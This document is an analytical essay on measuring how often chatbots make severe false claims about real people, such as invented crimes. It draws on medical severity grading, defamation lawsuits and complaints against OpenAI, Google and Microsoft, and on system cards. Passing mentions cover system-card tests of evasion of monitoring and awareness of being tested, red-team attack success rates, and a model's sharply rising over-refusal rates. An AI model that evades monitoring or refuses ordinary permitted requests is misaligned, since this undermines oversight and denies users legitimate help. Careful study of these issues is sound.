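Three findings that might otherwise have been published failed the checks. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input appeared to change its tail-shape parameter by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the change was 0.009. Each pilot estimate used only 100 completions from the tail, and a standard test of fit had not revealed the problem.

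The classifier produced another false finding because its scores cannot exceed 1. Scores for very toxic completions piled up just below that limit, which made the tails look heavy. When Zhou converted the scores to a scale without an upper limit, the tails were light. Finally, Zhou tried five cut-offs for where the tail begins. Two models appeared to have different tail shapes at one of them, but the estimates were unstable at nearby cut-offs.

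No pair of models passed every check, but only one of the six pairs had means and tail averages similar enough for a fair comparison. The difference in tail shape for that pair was 0.095, just below the required minimum of 0.10, and Zhou's procedure would detect a true difference of exactly 0.10 less than half the time. The study gives good reason to distrust small differences in estimated tail shape, but it doesn't prove that such differences never matter.

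This criticism does not apply to the tail average, which averages observed losses and assumes nothing about the tail's shape. Zhou recommends reporting it alongside the mean. Estimating it still takes a lot of data. Even with 30,000 prompts per model, two pairs of models had fairly similar tail averages but intervals too wide for Zhou to treat the models in each pair as equivalent.

Simple probabilities, such as the share of answers that contain a false accusation, don't depend on tail shape either. The prediction formula above also avoids this problem as long as τ is within the range of rates the evaluator has measured. Estimating the chance of an error worse than any in the sample is much riskier.

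### Severity scores from medicine

Worst-of-k scoring, a method used in medical benchmarks, could help find severe errors about people. An evaluator asks each question k times, keeps only the lowest-scoring answer, and averages those scores over all questions. OpenAI's HealthBench uses this method on 5,000 health conversations, with grading criteria written by 262 physicians. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance was about a third lower than average.

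A worst-of-k score depends heavily on k. If 1% of answers to a question are dangerous, the chance that at least one of k answers is dangerous is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, or about 10% for ten answers and 63% for 100. Scores can therefore be compared only at the same k. A small k will also usually miss very rare errors, since a one-in-10,000 error has only a 0.1% chance of appearing among ten answers.

Worst-of-k overstates the risk to a patient who reads one answer and acts on it. It fits defamation better, because a dentist can be harmed by any answer that anyone gets about her. If 100 prospective patients each ask a chatbot about her, one false accusation among the 100 answers could drive a patient away, even if the other 99 are good.

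The other method grades the severity of each error. Wu and colleagues started from real questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and altered details to protect patients' privacy. They chose ten cases from each of ten specialties and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or prescribing a drug. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9, producing 12,747 ratings.

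| Rating of an action | What counts as an error | Severity | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | Leaving it out | Severe | 24 |
| 8 | Leaving it out | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Leaving it out | Mild | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | Neither | Uncertain | 1/3 |
| 3 | Recommending it | Mild | 1 |
| 2 | Recommending it | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | Recommending it | Severe | 24 |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise it drops one level. This protects the results from one unusually strict rater, but it can undercount severe errors. If each physician independently had an 80% chance of recognising a severe error, all three would recognise it only 51% of the time.

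Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four medical search tools, and the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across these systems. Recommending nothing would have caused such an error in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The researchers caution that these are not rates of harm to real patients, partly because their grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it.

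The 1:8:24 weights are less well founded than the ratings. Wu and colleagues selected them because nearby weights gave similar rankings of the models. That suggests the ranking is stable, but not that a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one. The share of cases with a severe error is easier to interpret because it doesn't use the weights.

A benchmark can also grade how serious the situation in each question is. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, weighted 2,069 open-ended medical questions from 1 to 5 by clinical severity. The six models they tested did 13.3% worse in high-risk scenarios. Several of the researchers work for Medlinker, which makes the top-scoring model, so there is more reason to be cautious about the ranking than about the general drop.

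Grading thousands of answers requires automation, but language models can be unreliable judges of severity. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study by Nasser in which different models barely agreed on absolute scores (about 0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Wu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by having physicians settle the severity of each action in advance. Their grader only had to recognise which actions an answer recommended, and it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.80 against 0.78 on a similar scale).

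Evaluators could divide the work the same way for claims about people. A panel could rate the severity of different kinds of false claim in advance, from a wrong graduation year to an invented conviction for child abuse, and a model could match each false claim to a category. Omissions would matter much less than in medicine, but the panel would still need a category for damaging ones, such as reporting someone's arrest without mentioning their acquittal. Every sentence in such an answer could be true, so a checker that looked only for false claims would miss the omission.

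## Lawsuits and complaints by people whom chatbots described falsely

A panel that rates false claims by severity needs examples of the kinds chatbots make about people. Lawsuits and complaints supply these, along with some evidence of what happened next. Like case reports in medicine, they show that a harm can happen but not how often. Two of the main cases, both against Google, still rest on unproven allegations.

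### True details around a false accusation

In early 2023, constituents told Brian Hood, the mayor of a shire north of Melbourne, that ChatGPT was describing him as a criminal, according to Fortune (2023). According to the chatbot, he had taken part in bribing officials in Indonesia and Malaysia and had gone to prison for it. The bribery was real, but Hood had exposed it, as *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) explains.

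A test that checked only for a connection between Hood and the scandal would have passed that answer. His case also suggests separately testing people who appear in reports of a crime as whistleblowers, witnesses or victims. Their names appear close to words like "bribery" and "convicted" in training text, and no demographic attribute would identify them.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" ChatGPT answered that he was serving 21 years for murdering two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and trying to murder the third. noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf. noyb pointed out that the story included his real home town, the right number of sons and nearly the right age gap between them. In a statement that Euronews (2025) quoted, Holmen said he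 was most scared that someone could read the story and believe it.

The usual way of scoring biographies would give ChatGPT credit for those details. An answer that contains only ten false claims about a murder scores 0%. If it adds five true details about the man's town and family, it scores 33%, although his neighbours can now tell whom it describes. Evaluators could avoid this by counting the true identifying details around each severe error and rating the error as worse when there are many.

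The error in Jeffery Battle's case is harder to catch because every sentence was true of somebody. Battle, an aviation lecturer and US Air Force veteran, sued Microsoft in 2023. According to his complaint, Bing's summary of him listed his degrees and his company, then continued with "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". The man sentenced was Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had tried to join the Taliban. Browning calls this libel by juxtaposition. The summary linked to a Wikipedia page about the other man, so a checker that compared each sentence with its source could have approved all of them. To find the error, it would also have to check whether the sources describe the same person.

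### Readers and belief

Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI over a false ChatGPT answer that only one person is known to have read. That reader, Frederick Riehl, who edits a website about guns, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights organisation. ChatGPT's summary named Walters as the defendant and included an accusation that he had embezzled the foundation's money. The real lawsuit was against officials in Washington state and did not involve Walters. When Riehl asked for the text of the complaint, ChatGPT invented that too, including a case number.

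According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Riehl was suspicious from the start and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI on three grounds, each sufficient by itself: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had conceded that he suffered no actual damages.

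A severity scale would put an invented embezzlement near the top. It would not record that the only known reader disbelieved it. For that, an evaluator needs to estimate the number of times a reader sees an accusation and believes it:

believed accusations = N × p × b.

N is the number of times people ask about the person, p is the share of answers that contain the accusation, and b is the share of those answers that the reader believes. If people ask about a dentist 2,000 times in a year, 1% of the answers accuse her of fraud, and readers believe half of those, then readers believe the accusation 10 times (N × p × b). In Walters' case, N × p was at least 1, but the only known reader did not believe the accusation.

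Robby Starbuck's case against Google shows how hard it is for an outsider to find N × p. Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker, alleges that Google's chatbots gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users, a figure he got from the chatbot itself. Google replied that he could not rely on its AI's output while alleging that the output was habitually false. Judge Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, accepted the figure for now, because a Delaware court deciding whether to dismiss a case asks only whether the claim could possibly succeed. Her ruling in July 2026 let the case proceed without deciding whether any of the allegations are true.

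The figure deserves very little weight, because a language model can make up a seven-digit number as easily as a criminal record. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, in Reason (2025), doubts that a chatbot's statements about the facts are evidence at all. Google's own records would be much better evidence, and Starbuck can now ask for them in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. A lawsuit could therefore produce a count of readers that no outside auditor could obtain.

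There is a little evidence about whether people believe chatbots' false statements about others. Starbuck alleges that one woman asked him whether the assault allegations she had seen were true, and that someone else believed he had joined the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. He names neither person. Researchers could learn more from an experiment in which they show people a chatbot's answer about a stranger, with its usual disclaimer, and ask whether they would still hire that person.

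### Recurrence after notice

Starbuck says that he first alerted Google publicly in December 2023 and that its legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025. He is suing over 22 statements that he says the chatbots made from August 14 to October 17, 2025. Nine accuse him of sexual assault or other sexual misconduct, and four place him at the Capitol riot. Others include an invented conviction for assault and a story in which he shot a man in the leg. He also alleges that the chatbots made up sources for their claims.

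Counting how often a model repeats an error that a user flagged, as the GPT-6 Astra card does, might miss much of this. If Starbuck had flagged only the claim about the riot, 18 of the 22 statements would not count as repeats. An evaluator should also count new severe errors about a person who has already complained. The ruling in *Starbuck v. Google* doesn't give the number of questions that produced the 22 statements, so neither rate can be calculated from it. The chatbot would have defamed him in every answer if there were 22 questions, but in only 0.1% of answers if there were 22,000.

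Starbuck had earlier sued Meta because its chatbot falsely put him at the Capitol riot, but he later dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). If his allegations against Google are right, a user who checked one company's chatbot against the other's could have found the same false claim in both. News coverage of the first lawsuit may have contributed to the second error by putting his name beside the riot in more articles. Other people's public complaints could have the same side effect.

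James Keene's lawsuit against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, has the clearest timeline. Keene is an author who says he once worked undercover for the FBI, and the television series *Black Bird* dramatises his story. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case go ahead in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14. The table gives some of the statements he alleges, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), with the time since his first complaint to Google on May 27, 2025.

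| Date | What Google's summary allegedly stated | Days after first complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 24–30, 2025 | Serving life without parole for multiple convictions | −3 to 3 |
| June 15, 2026 | Serving life without parole in North Carolina | 384 |
| July 8, 2026 | "successful drug/gun dealer" | 407 |
| September 27, 2026 | "former drug-dealing kingpin" | 488 |
| September 28, 2026 | Sentenced to ten years for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy | 489 |

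Keene also alleges that Google described him as the murderer of three women and apologised privately for an unknown error by its AI. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October.

Google had not fixed the problem after 489 days if every false statement counts, while the last dated recurrence of the life sentence claim came after 384 days. The September statements are less severe than the earlier ones, and Keene disputes a narrower part of them, denying that he sold guns, faced weapons charges or was a kingpin. A report on time to correction therefore needs to specify which errors it covers and how severe they are. For someone whose case is still open, it can give only a minimum time.

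Because a chatbot's answers vary, one answer without the false accusation doesn't show that a correction worked. If 5% of answers still contain the accusation, a single check has a 95% chance of missing it. By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about 60 answers, all without the accusation, to rule out a rate above 5% with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 to rule out a rate above 0.1%. The evaluator should also vary the question and repeat the test after each model update. Battle alleges that Microsoft removed the false summary about him several times and that it came back under different web addresses.

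Hood said that a newer version of ChatGPT correctly described him as a whistleblower. noyb reported that ChatGPT stopped accusing Holmen after an update, and linked the change to the chatbot's new ability to search the web, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*. Both improvements came with changes to the whole product, so neither case shows that OpenAI could correct an error about one person on request. OpenAI sent only a template reply to Holmen's own request.

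### How the law counts errors

A person who sues for defamation doesn't have to show that a chatbot is inaccurate on average, and a company can't defend itself by producing accurate biographies of other people. In Delaware the claimant has to prove five things:

- the statement was defamatory
- it reached a third party
- it referred to the claimant
- the third party would understand it as defamatory
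- it caused injury

Each of the five lawsuits and complaints concerns a single person. Defamation law varies by state. The judge in *Walters* gave weight to Riehl's disbelief, but Adams noted that Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

Average error rates matter again when a court considers fault. In the United States, a public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person often has to prove only negligence. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing it would make mistakes. The judge replied that this reasoning would make a developer liable for every error, however much care it took, and that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. OpenAI's expert called the company's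 efforts to prevent such errors industry-leading, and Walters did not dispute that.

Goldman objects that a company as large as OpenAI essentially sets the industry standard against which courts will judge it. Published measurements could give claimants an independent standard. If three chatbots falsely accuse one person in 100,000 and a fourth falsely accuses one in 1,000, a victim of the fourth can argue that its developer could have taken more care. The victim would need a per-person rate for severe errors, because chatbots with low average error rates could still differ this much.

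Whether someone warned the company matters because it bears on what the company knew. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect the false output. Starbuck and Keene say they warned Google, and Volokh thinks Starbuck's allegation might be enough for actual malice if he can prove it. Starbuck would still have to show that the people responsible for the output knew of the problem. Records of each complaint and of later tests on the same name would help settle that question.

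European data protection law also protects people individually, but it applies even if nobody else has read the false statement. Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. noyb argues that OpenAI broke this rule when ChatGPT produced the murder story. It asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. Holmen was the only known reader of the story, so he would struggle to prove publication in a defamation case, but the accuracy rule could help him before anyone else saw it.

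The word "reasonable" leaves room for argument about how much a company must do for each person. The Irish regulator has taken over as lead authority, and noyb still listed the complaint as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing it.

### The companies' replies

Companies often point to disclaimers. OpenAI warned Riehl in its terms that output might not "accurately reflect real people, places, or facts". Google argued in a brief in Keene's case, summarised by Mealey's in *Google* (2026), that its disclaimers keep ordinary users from taking AI Overviews as fact. The Georgia judge gave weight to such warnings. The judges in Delaware and Illinois have not yet ruled on the warnings' effect, partly because the parties have not established which ones users saw.

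A court in Munich took a stricter view in a case brought by two publishing companies. In 2026, it issued a preliminary injunction against Google because AI Overviews had linked the companies to scams. According to Malwarebytes' *Google can be liable for false AI Overviews, court rules* (2026), the court held that telling users to double-check an answer does not remove liability for it. Google plans to appeal.

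Browning makes a good point against relying on disclaimers. Readers know that newspapers make mistakes too, but that doesn't protect a newspaper that libels someone. A general warning also applies equally to true and false sentences, so it doesn't help readers decide which to doubt. The experiment on hiring could test whether disclaimers reduce belief by showing a disclaimer to only half the participants.

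The companies also reply that users provoke the false statements. OpenAI said that Riehl had intentionally misused ChatGPT, and Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, notes that he got the accusation only after several failed attempts to obtain a summary. Google suggests that manipulative prompts produced the chatbot's supposed admission that its makers had engineered it to harm Starbuck. This objection has some force, because an evaluator who presses a model until it defames someone has shown that it can, but not that ordinary users will see such statements.

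The objection fails for Holmen, who asked a neutral question. It is also weak in the Munich case. The accusation appeared when users added the word "scam" to the publishers' names, but *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* reports that Google's own autocomplete suggested that word. Evaluators should therefore report results separately for neutral questions, leading questions and deliberate attempts to provoke an accusation, and count any wording the product suggests as ordinary use.

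Companies also cite technical limits. OpenAI told the Georgia court that all publicly available large language models could produce false information. That may be true, but a model can avoid many errors about private people by declining to answer, as the theory of hallucination discussed earlier allows. OpenAI responded to Holmen's complaint by saying that ChatGPT had since gained web search, which improves its accuracy. Search doesn't prevent all such errors, though. AI Overviews draw on search results, yet Keene alleges that one cited a Wikipedia article for the claim that he had a life sentence, when the article contained no such claim. The Munich court found that another had confused the publishers with different companies.

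According to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, a Google spokesperson replied on social media in October 2025 that Starbuck's claims mostly concerned errors that Google had addressed in 2023 in Bard, an older chatbot. But in the case that Adams let proceed, Starbuck dates all 22 statements to the second half of 2025.

### Blocking a name

A company can stop a chatbot from defaming someone by preventing it from writing that person's name. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT broke off its answers when it was about to write certain names, including Brian Hood's. Such a filter works immediately, requires no retraining and blocks false claims that nobody has anticipated. This is an advantage over correcting statements one by one for someone like Starbuck, who alleges that a new accusation appears every few days.

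But a block removes true statements along with false ones. Hood had said months earlier that ChatGPT was describing him correctly, so by then the filter was hiding the fact that he had exposed a crime. A block also hinders users with no interest in the person, because a chatbot that can't write a name can't properly summarise a contract or translate a letter that contains it.

Whether a block is worthwhile depends on how often the chatbot makes the accusation. By the earlier rule for when a model should abstain, if an accusation does 99 times as much harm as a good answer does good, blocking helps only when more than 1% of answers contain the accusation. A company that hasn't measured that share can't tell whether a block does more good than harm.

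This calculation also doesn't show who is harmed by a name filter. If 50 people share a name, a filter that protects one of them makes the other 49 impossible to look up, which could hurt a plumber who depends on being found. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, expects the Munich ruling to push search companies to leave businesses with ambiguous names out of AI answers entirely. This is a forecast, but the incentive is plausible because a business can sue over a false statement more easily than over an omission.

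A name filter can also fail to protect the person it is meant for. One that blocked "Jeffery Battle" would not catch "Jeffrey Battle", and no list of names would catch a description such as "the aviation lecturer who joined the Taliban". A narrower rule, under which the chatbot discusses the person but declines questions about crimes, would affect namesakes less. But the chatbot would have to recognise accusations however they were phrased, and it would still withhold true information about people who have been convicted.

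Blocking a person's name can also distort an audit, because the error rate for that person is then zero even if the model would defame them without the filter. Evaluators should count blocked names as abstentions, and companies should test the underlying model as well as the filtered product.

### The people who never complain

These cases don't give an error rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many people ask chatbots about someone by name, or what share of the answers accuse that person of a crime. Lists of wrongful arrests after face recognition searches don't give a rate either. Six complaints would mean 60 victims if one victim in ten complains, but 600,000 if only one in 100,000 does.

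The people who complain are also unusual in that most have a public profile. Hood was a mayor, Walters has a national radio audience, Starbuck runs large social media campaigns, and Keene's story reached television. Only Holmen had no public profile, and a specialist organisation represented him. Yet the theory of hallucination predicts more factual errors about people who have rarely been written about. The shortage of private claimants is weak evidence that chatbots describe private people accurately, since it could equally mean that these people rarely find out about the errors or can't afford to act.

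People can sue or complain only if they discover the false statement. Hood heard about it from constituents, Walters heard from Riehl, and Holmen happened to ask the chatbot about himself. An employer who reads a false claim that an applicant is a convicted thief may hire someone else without the applicant ever learning why.

Victims who do find out face large costs if they sue. Hood told The Courier, in *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*, that expense was "a huge factor" in his decision not to sue, and that the case would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. He would also have had to prove how many people had read the false claim. In October 2024 a judge sent Battle's lawsuit to private arbitration because he had accepted Microsoft's terms of service, so there will be no public ruling on Bing's description of him.

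## What AI companies report about errors on real people, and what they could report

People who never learn what a chatbot wrote about them don't sue, so lawsuits don't reveal every error. A company can question its own model as often as it likes, so it can find some of these people before any harm occurs. It could then publish the results in the model's system card. OpenAI's cards give error rates for answers and for claims, but neither rate shows how many people the errors affect.

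### OpenAI and Anthropic

For the GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026, OpenAI reused ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. Astra made substantially fewer errors in these conversations than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones. OpenAI warns that the rates of new and repeated errors are both much higher than in ordinary use, because it picked conversations especially prone to hallucination. In this section of the card, OpenAI does not sort the errors by severity or by the person they concern.

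Flagged conversations are a poor place to look for false accusations. Users flag an error only if they notice it, so a user who believes a false claim that a dentist committed fraud won't flag it. OpenAI also de-identifies the conversations, but doesn't explain in the section whether that removes the names of the people users asked about. If it does, the test can't show whether Astra would accuse any of them.

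The test has become routine. The same section title appears in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, opens with seven findings, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. They cover cybersecurity, AI self-improvement, alignment, resistance to misuse, awareness of being tested, evasion of monitoring and protection against copying. None concerns factual errors about people. That reflects the company's priorities, but OpenAI may have tested for such errors without including them in its highlights.

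Outsiders have also criticised how little OpenAI explains about its hallucination tests. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) quotes Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that the Astra card omits even the number of test items. That number matters because OpenAI changed the hallucination rate in Astra's launch post from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so the numbers were its best estimates.

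Readers can't judge that explanation without knowing how many items the test had. With 500 items, a rate of 4.2% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 6%, and a second run could easily give a different figure. With 10,000 items, the interval would be 3.8% to 4.6%, and a fall to 2% would almost certainly mean that OpenAI had changed the test or the model.

An earlier card, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), covers GPT-5.2 and uses more typical conversations. Its prompts represent real ChatGPT traffic, and a grading model with web access looks for errors. OpenAI reports the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers with at least one major error. The share of wrong claims is usually much lower because most answers contain many claims, as OpenAI explained when it launched the model. The card shows these rates only in charts, so the last three rows of the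 table use figures reported by Aigazine, a news site. The first row comes from an older OpenAI chart.

| Chart and model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older chart, GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.2 card, GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.2 card, GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 card, GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 Thinking appears in both charts. Its rate of wrong claims in the later chart is about a quarter of the rate in the earlier one, but its rate of answers with a major error is 50% higher. The prompts, the grader, the model version or the way of splitting answers into claims must have changed. Rates from different cards therefore can't show whether models are improving, and OpenAI reruns older models for comparison.

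The GPT-5.2 card breaks its factuality results down by topic. With web browsing, under 1% of claims were wrong in each of five areas, including law and current events. Many answers about law and current events name real people, so OpenAI could also group the same claims by person.

The closest thing in the card to a comparison between people is a fairness test based on users' names. A user introduces themselves with a name more common among men or among women, then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." A grading model checks whether the answers differ in ways that reflect harmful stereotypes. OpenAI estimates that the 600-odd prompts are about ten times harder than ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by ten and reports 0.00997 for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The test concerns only the person who receives the answer, so it doesn't cover false statements about anyone else.

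OpenAI already has most of the methods it would need for a test of errors about real people. The Astra card grades misaligned behaviour in coding by severity, and reports about 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also counts worst cases. In one test of resistance to misuse, Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a fixed number of attempts. In another, by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for the earlier model. Grading by severity and counting worst cases would also work for false accusations.

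There is less evidence on Anthropic. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model rejected false premises 80.0% of the time in one test. A defamation test could use the same method, for example by asking "What was Jane Smith convicted of?" when she has no convictions. But the 80.0% is an average over many premises, so it doesn't show how often the model rejects a false premise that someone committed a crime.

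### Apertus 1.5

The developers of Apertus 1.5, an open model from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS, tested it for defamation of private people. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how they questioned each candidate version by hand before deciding whether to release it. They considered a user who looks up a real person and gets information that is partly wrong and damaging. One test used a two-stage prompt about a lawsuit that did not exist, to see whether the model would treat the lawsuit as real. The other checked whether the model wrote biographies with enough correct detail to identify a private person but with false claims about their life.

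Xu and colleagues ran both tests in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian because it has less training text and a different alphabet. The model usually refused to write a biography. When it wrote one, it added a disclaimer or gave too little detail for a reader to connect the text with a real person. It also almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in Serbian, which was also the exception in a separate test of harmful health advice. They decided that these weaknesses should not block the release because the model did better than other widely used open models.

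They published no rates and didn't report how many names they tried or how many answers they read. Readers can't tell whether the Serbian result reflects one failure or fifty, and developers of the next version will have no figure to improve on.

The refusals may also come from general caution. OR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that look harmful but mostly aren't. On its hard part, the smaller Apertus model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% after the first stage of fine-tuning to 81.5% in the final version, and the larger model's rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Xu and colleagues note that some of these requests deserve a refusal, so only the trend is meaningful. Still, a model this cautious would probably refuse many questions about private people whether or not it knew the answers.

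Xu and colleagues also compared their tests with a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. The list has a separate item for defamation, alongside hate, violent crimes and child sexual exploitation. Xu and colleagues match it to a broader item in NIST's risk framework, "Confabulation / Hallucinations". A separate item helps developers remember to test for defamation, but listing a hazard doesn't measure it. They mark the item as evaluated because of their manual tests and the HalluLens benchmark, although HalluLens's invented subjects include no people. The mark doesn't show how many names a developer tested, which could be three or ten thousand.

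### A design for measuring severe errors

A company could use existing methods to measure severe errors about people. The design below combines methods from earlier sections, but the combination is untested and is not an established standard.

1. Recruit consenting people at several levels of fame. Oversample people at high risk, and weight the results accordingly.
2. Fix the questions in advance. Neutral questions ask who someone is, and leading questions assume wrongdoing. Each question includes a town or job, so that the chatbot can tell which person it concerns.
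3. Ask each question many times, each time in a new chat, using the product as an ordinary user gets it.
4. Have a language model list the distinct claims about each person and match them to a severity scale that a panel has set beforehand.
5. Ask each participant to mark the false claims, and check any accusation against court or professional records where these exist.
6. Ask again about everyone who had a severe error, to measure how often it appears.
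7. Report the errors through the company's ordinary complaint form, then repeat the questions a month later and after each model update.

At least one leading question should allow only a one-word answer, because a strict format can make a model more likely to guess. OpenAI removed images from prompts and then asked GPT-5.2 Thinking about them. The model made up an answer 88.8% of the time when the prompt imposed a strict format, such as a single number, and 54% of the time when it didn't. An employer who demands a yes or no about an applicant's criminal record might push a chatbot into guessing in the same way.

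Step 4 is the least reliable, because participants see only the claims that the model lists. If the model misses an accusation, nobody will check that accusation. The evaluator can estimate how often this happens by having people read a random sample of complete answers.

A safety report would then include the number of people per 10,000 with at least one severe error, the tail average, the abstention rate, results by language and group, and how often errors came back after a correction. It would also give the number of people and answers behind each figure. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, suggested to Forlini that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published score, which would suit these results too.

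### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator recruits 6,000 adults in one country and collects 20 answers to neutral questions about each person. The high-risk group includes everyone, regardless of fame, who shares a name with a convicted criminal or appears in crime reports as a witness, victim or whistleblower.

| Group | Share of adults | People tested | People with a severe error | Per 10,000 | Answers that abstain |
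| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost nothing published | 80% | 3,000 | 3 | 10 | 85% |
| Some coverage, such as local news | 17% | 1,500 | 6 | 40 | 40% |
| Extensive coverage | 1% | 500 | 4 | 80 | 5% |
| High risk | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 200 | 30% |
| All adults, weighted | 100% | 6,000 | 33 | 20 | 75% |

The overall rate weights each group by its share of the population:

0.80 × 10 + 0.17 × 40 + 0.01 × 80 + 0.02 × 200 = 19.6 people per 10,000.

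The unweighted rate would be 55 per 10,000 (33 of 6,000 people), nearly three times the weighted rate of 19.6, because the evaluator deliberately recruited people at high risk. The 95% confidence interval for the weighted rate is about 10 to 36 per 10,000. It is wide because the three people about whom almost nothing has been published account for 8 of the 19.6, and one more person like them would add nearly 3.

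In a country with 50 million adults, 20 per 10,000 is about 100,000 people, with an interval of about 50,000 to 180,000. The chatbot would be likely to accuse each of these people if someone asked about them 20 times, but nobody has ever asked it about many of them. The count leaves out most people about whom errors are rare. If 1% of the answers about someone contain a severe error, there is an 82% chance that none of 20 answers will.

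Next, the evaluator collects 100 new answers about each of the 33 people. Suppose that, after weighting, 25% of these contain a severe error. The tail average for the worst-affected 1% of people (100 in every 10,000) is then about

19.6 / 100 × 25% = 4.9%,

if the other 80 people in that 1% have a rate of zero. If a second chatbot made severe errors about just as many people but repeated them in only 5% of the new answers, its tail average would be about 1%.

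These errors would barely affect an average error rate. About 0.05% of all the neutral answers would contain one (0.196% × 25%). If answers average 20 claims and a severe error is a single claim, severe errors would make up about 0.0025% of claims. If a chatbot's claim error rate were 0.8%, eliminating all of them would leave a rate that still rounds to 0.8%.

The evaluator gets a separate result from 20 answers to leading questions. If that result is 75 people per 10,000, the report should not combine it with the 20 per 10,000 from neutral questions, because the combined figure would depend on the mix of questions.

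To compare languages, the evaluator can ask about the same people in each one. Suppose the evaluator asks about 2,000 participants in both English and Serbian, and the chatbot makes a severe error about nine of them only in Serbian and about one only in English. If the chatbot were equally reliable in both languages, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. Because the people are the same, the difference can't be due to a harder Serbian sample. The same method can compare two versions of a model, which would otherwise need a far larger sample.

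Comparisons between ethnic groups or age groups are harder, since nobody belongs to all of them. If one of 600 people in a group has a severe error, the rate is 17 per 10,000, but the confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 93. A company could combine results from several releases, or compare groups on milder errors, which are more common. It shouldn't present finding no severe errors in a small group as evidence of safety, because zero errors among 600 people still leaves an upper limit of 50 per 10,000.

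Finally, the evaluator files complaints about the 33 people and a month later collects 300 answers about each. Suppose 27 people have no severe error, four have the same one as before and two have a new one. The evaluator would report a recurrence rate of 6 in 33, or 18%, with an interval of about 7% to 35%, and list the new errors separately. For each of the 27, finding no severe errors in 300 answers indicates a remaining rate of at most about 1%.

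### Objections

People will disagree about which errors are severe. A false report of bankruptcy might ruin an accountant but hardly matter to a retired teacher. A panel can't anticipate every case, but the evaluator can publish the result under stricter and looser definitions. Suppose the rate is 16 per 10,000 if all three panel members must consider an error severe, 20 if two must, and 27 if one is enough. All three figures lie within the sampling interval of 10 to 36, so the limited sample adds more uncertainty than the disagreement does. If the results differed by a factor of ten, the company would have to publish the categories separately and let readers choose which to use.

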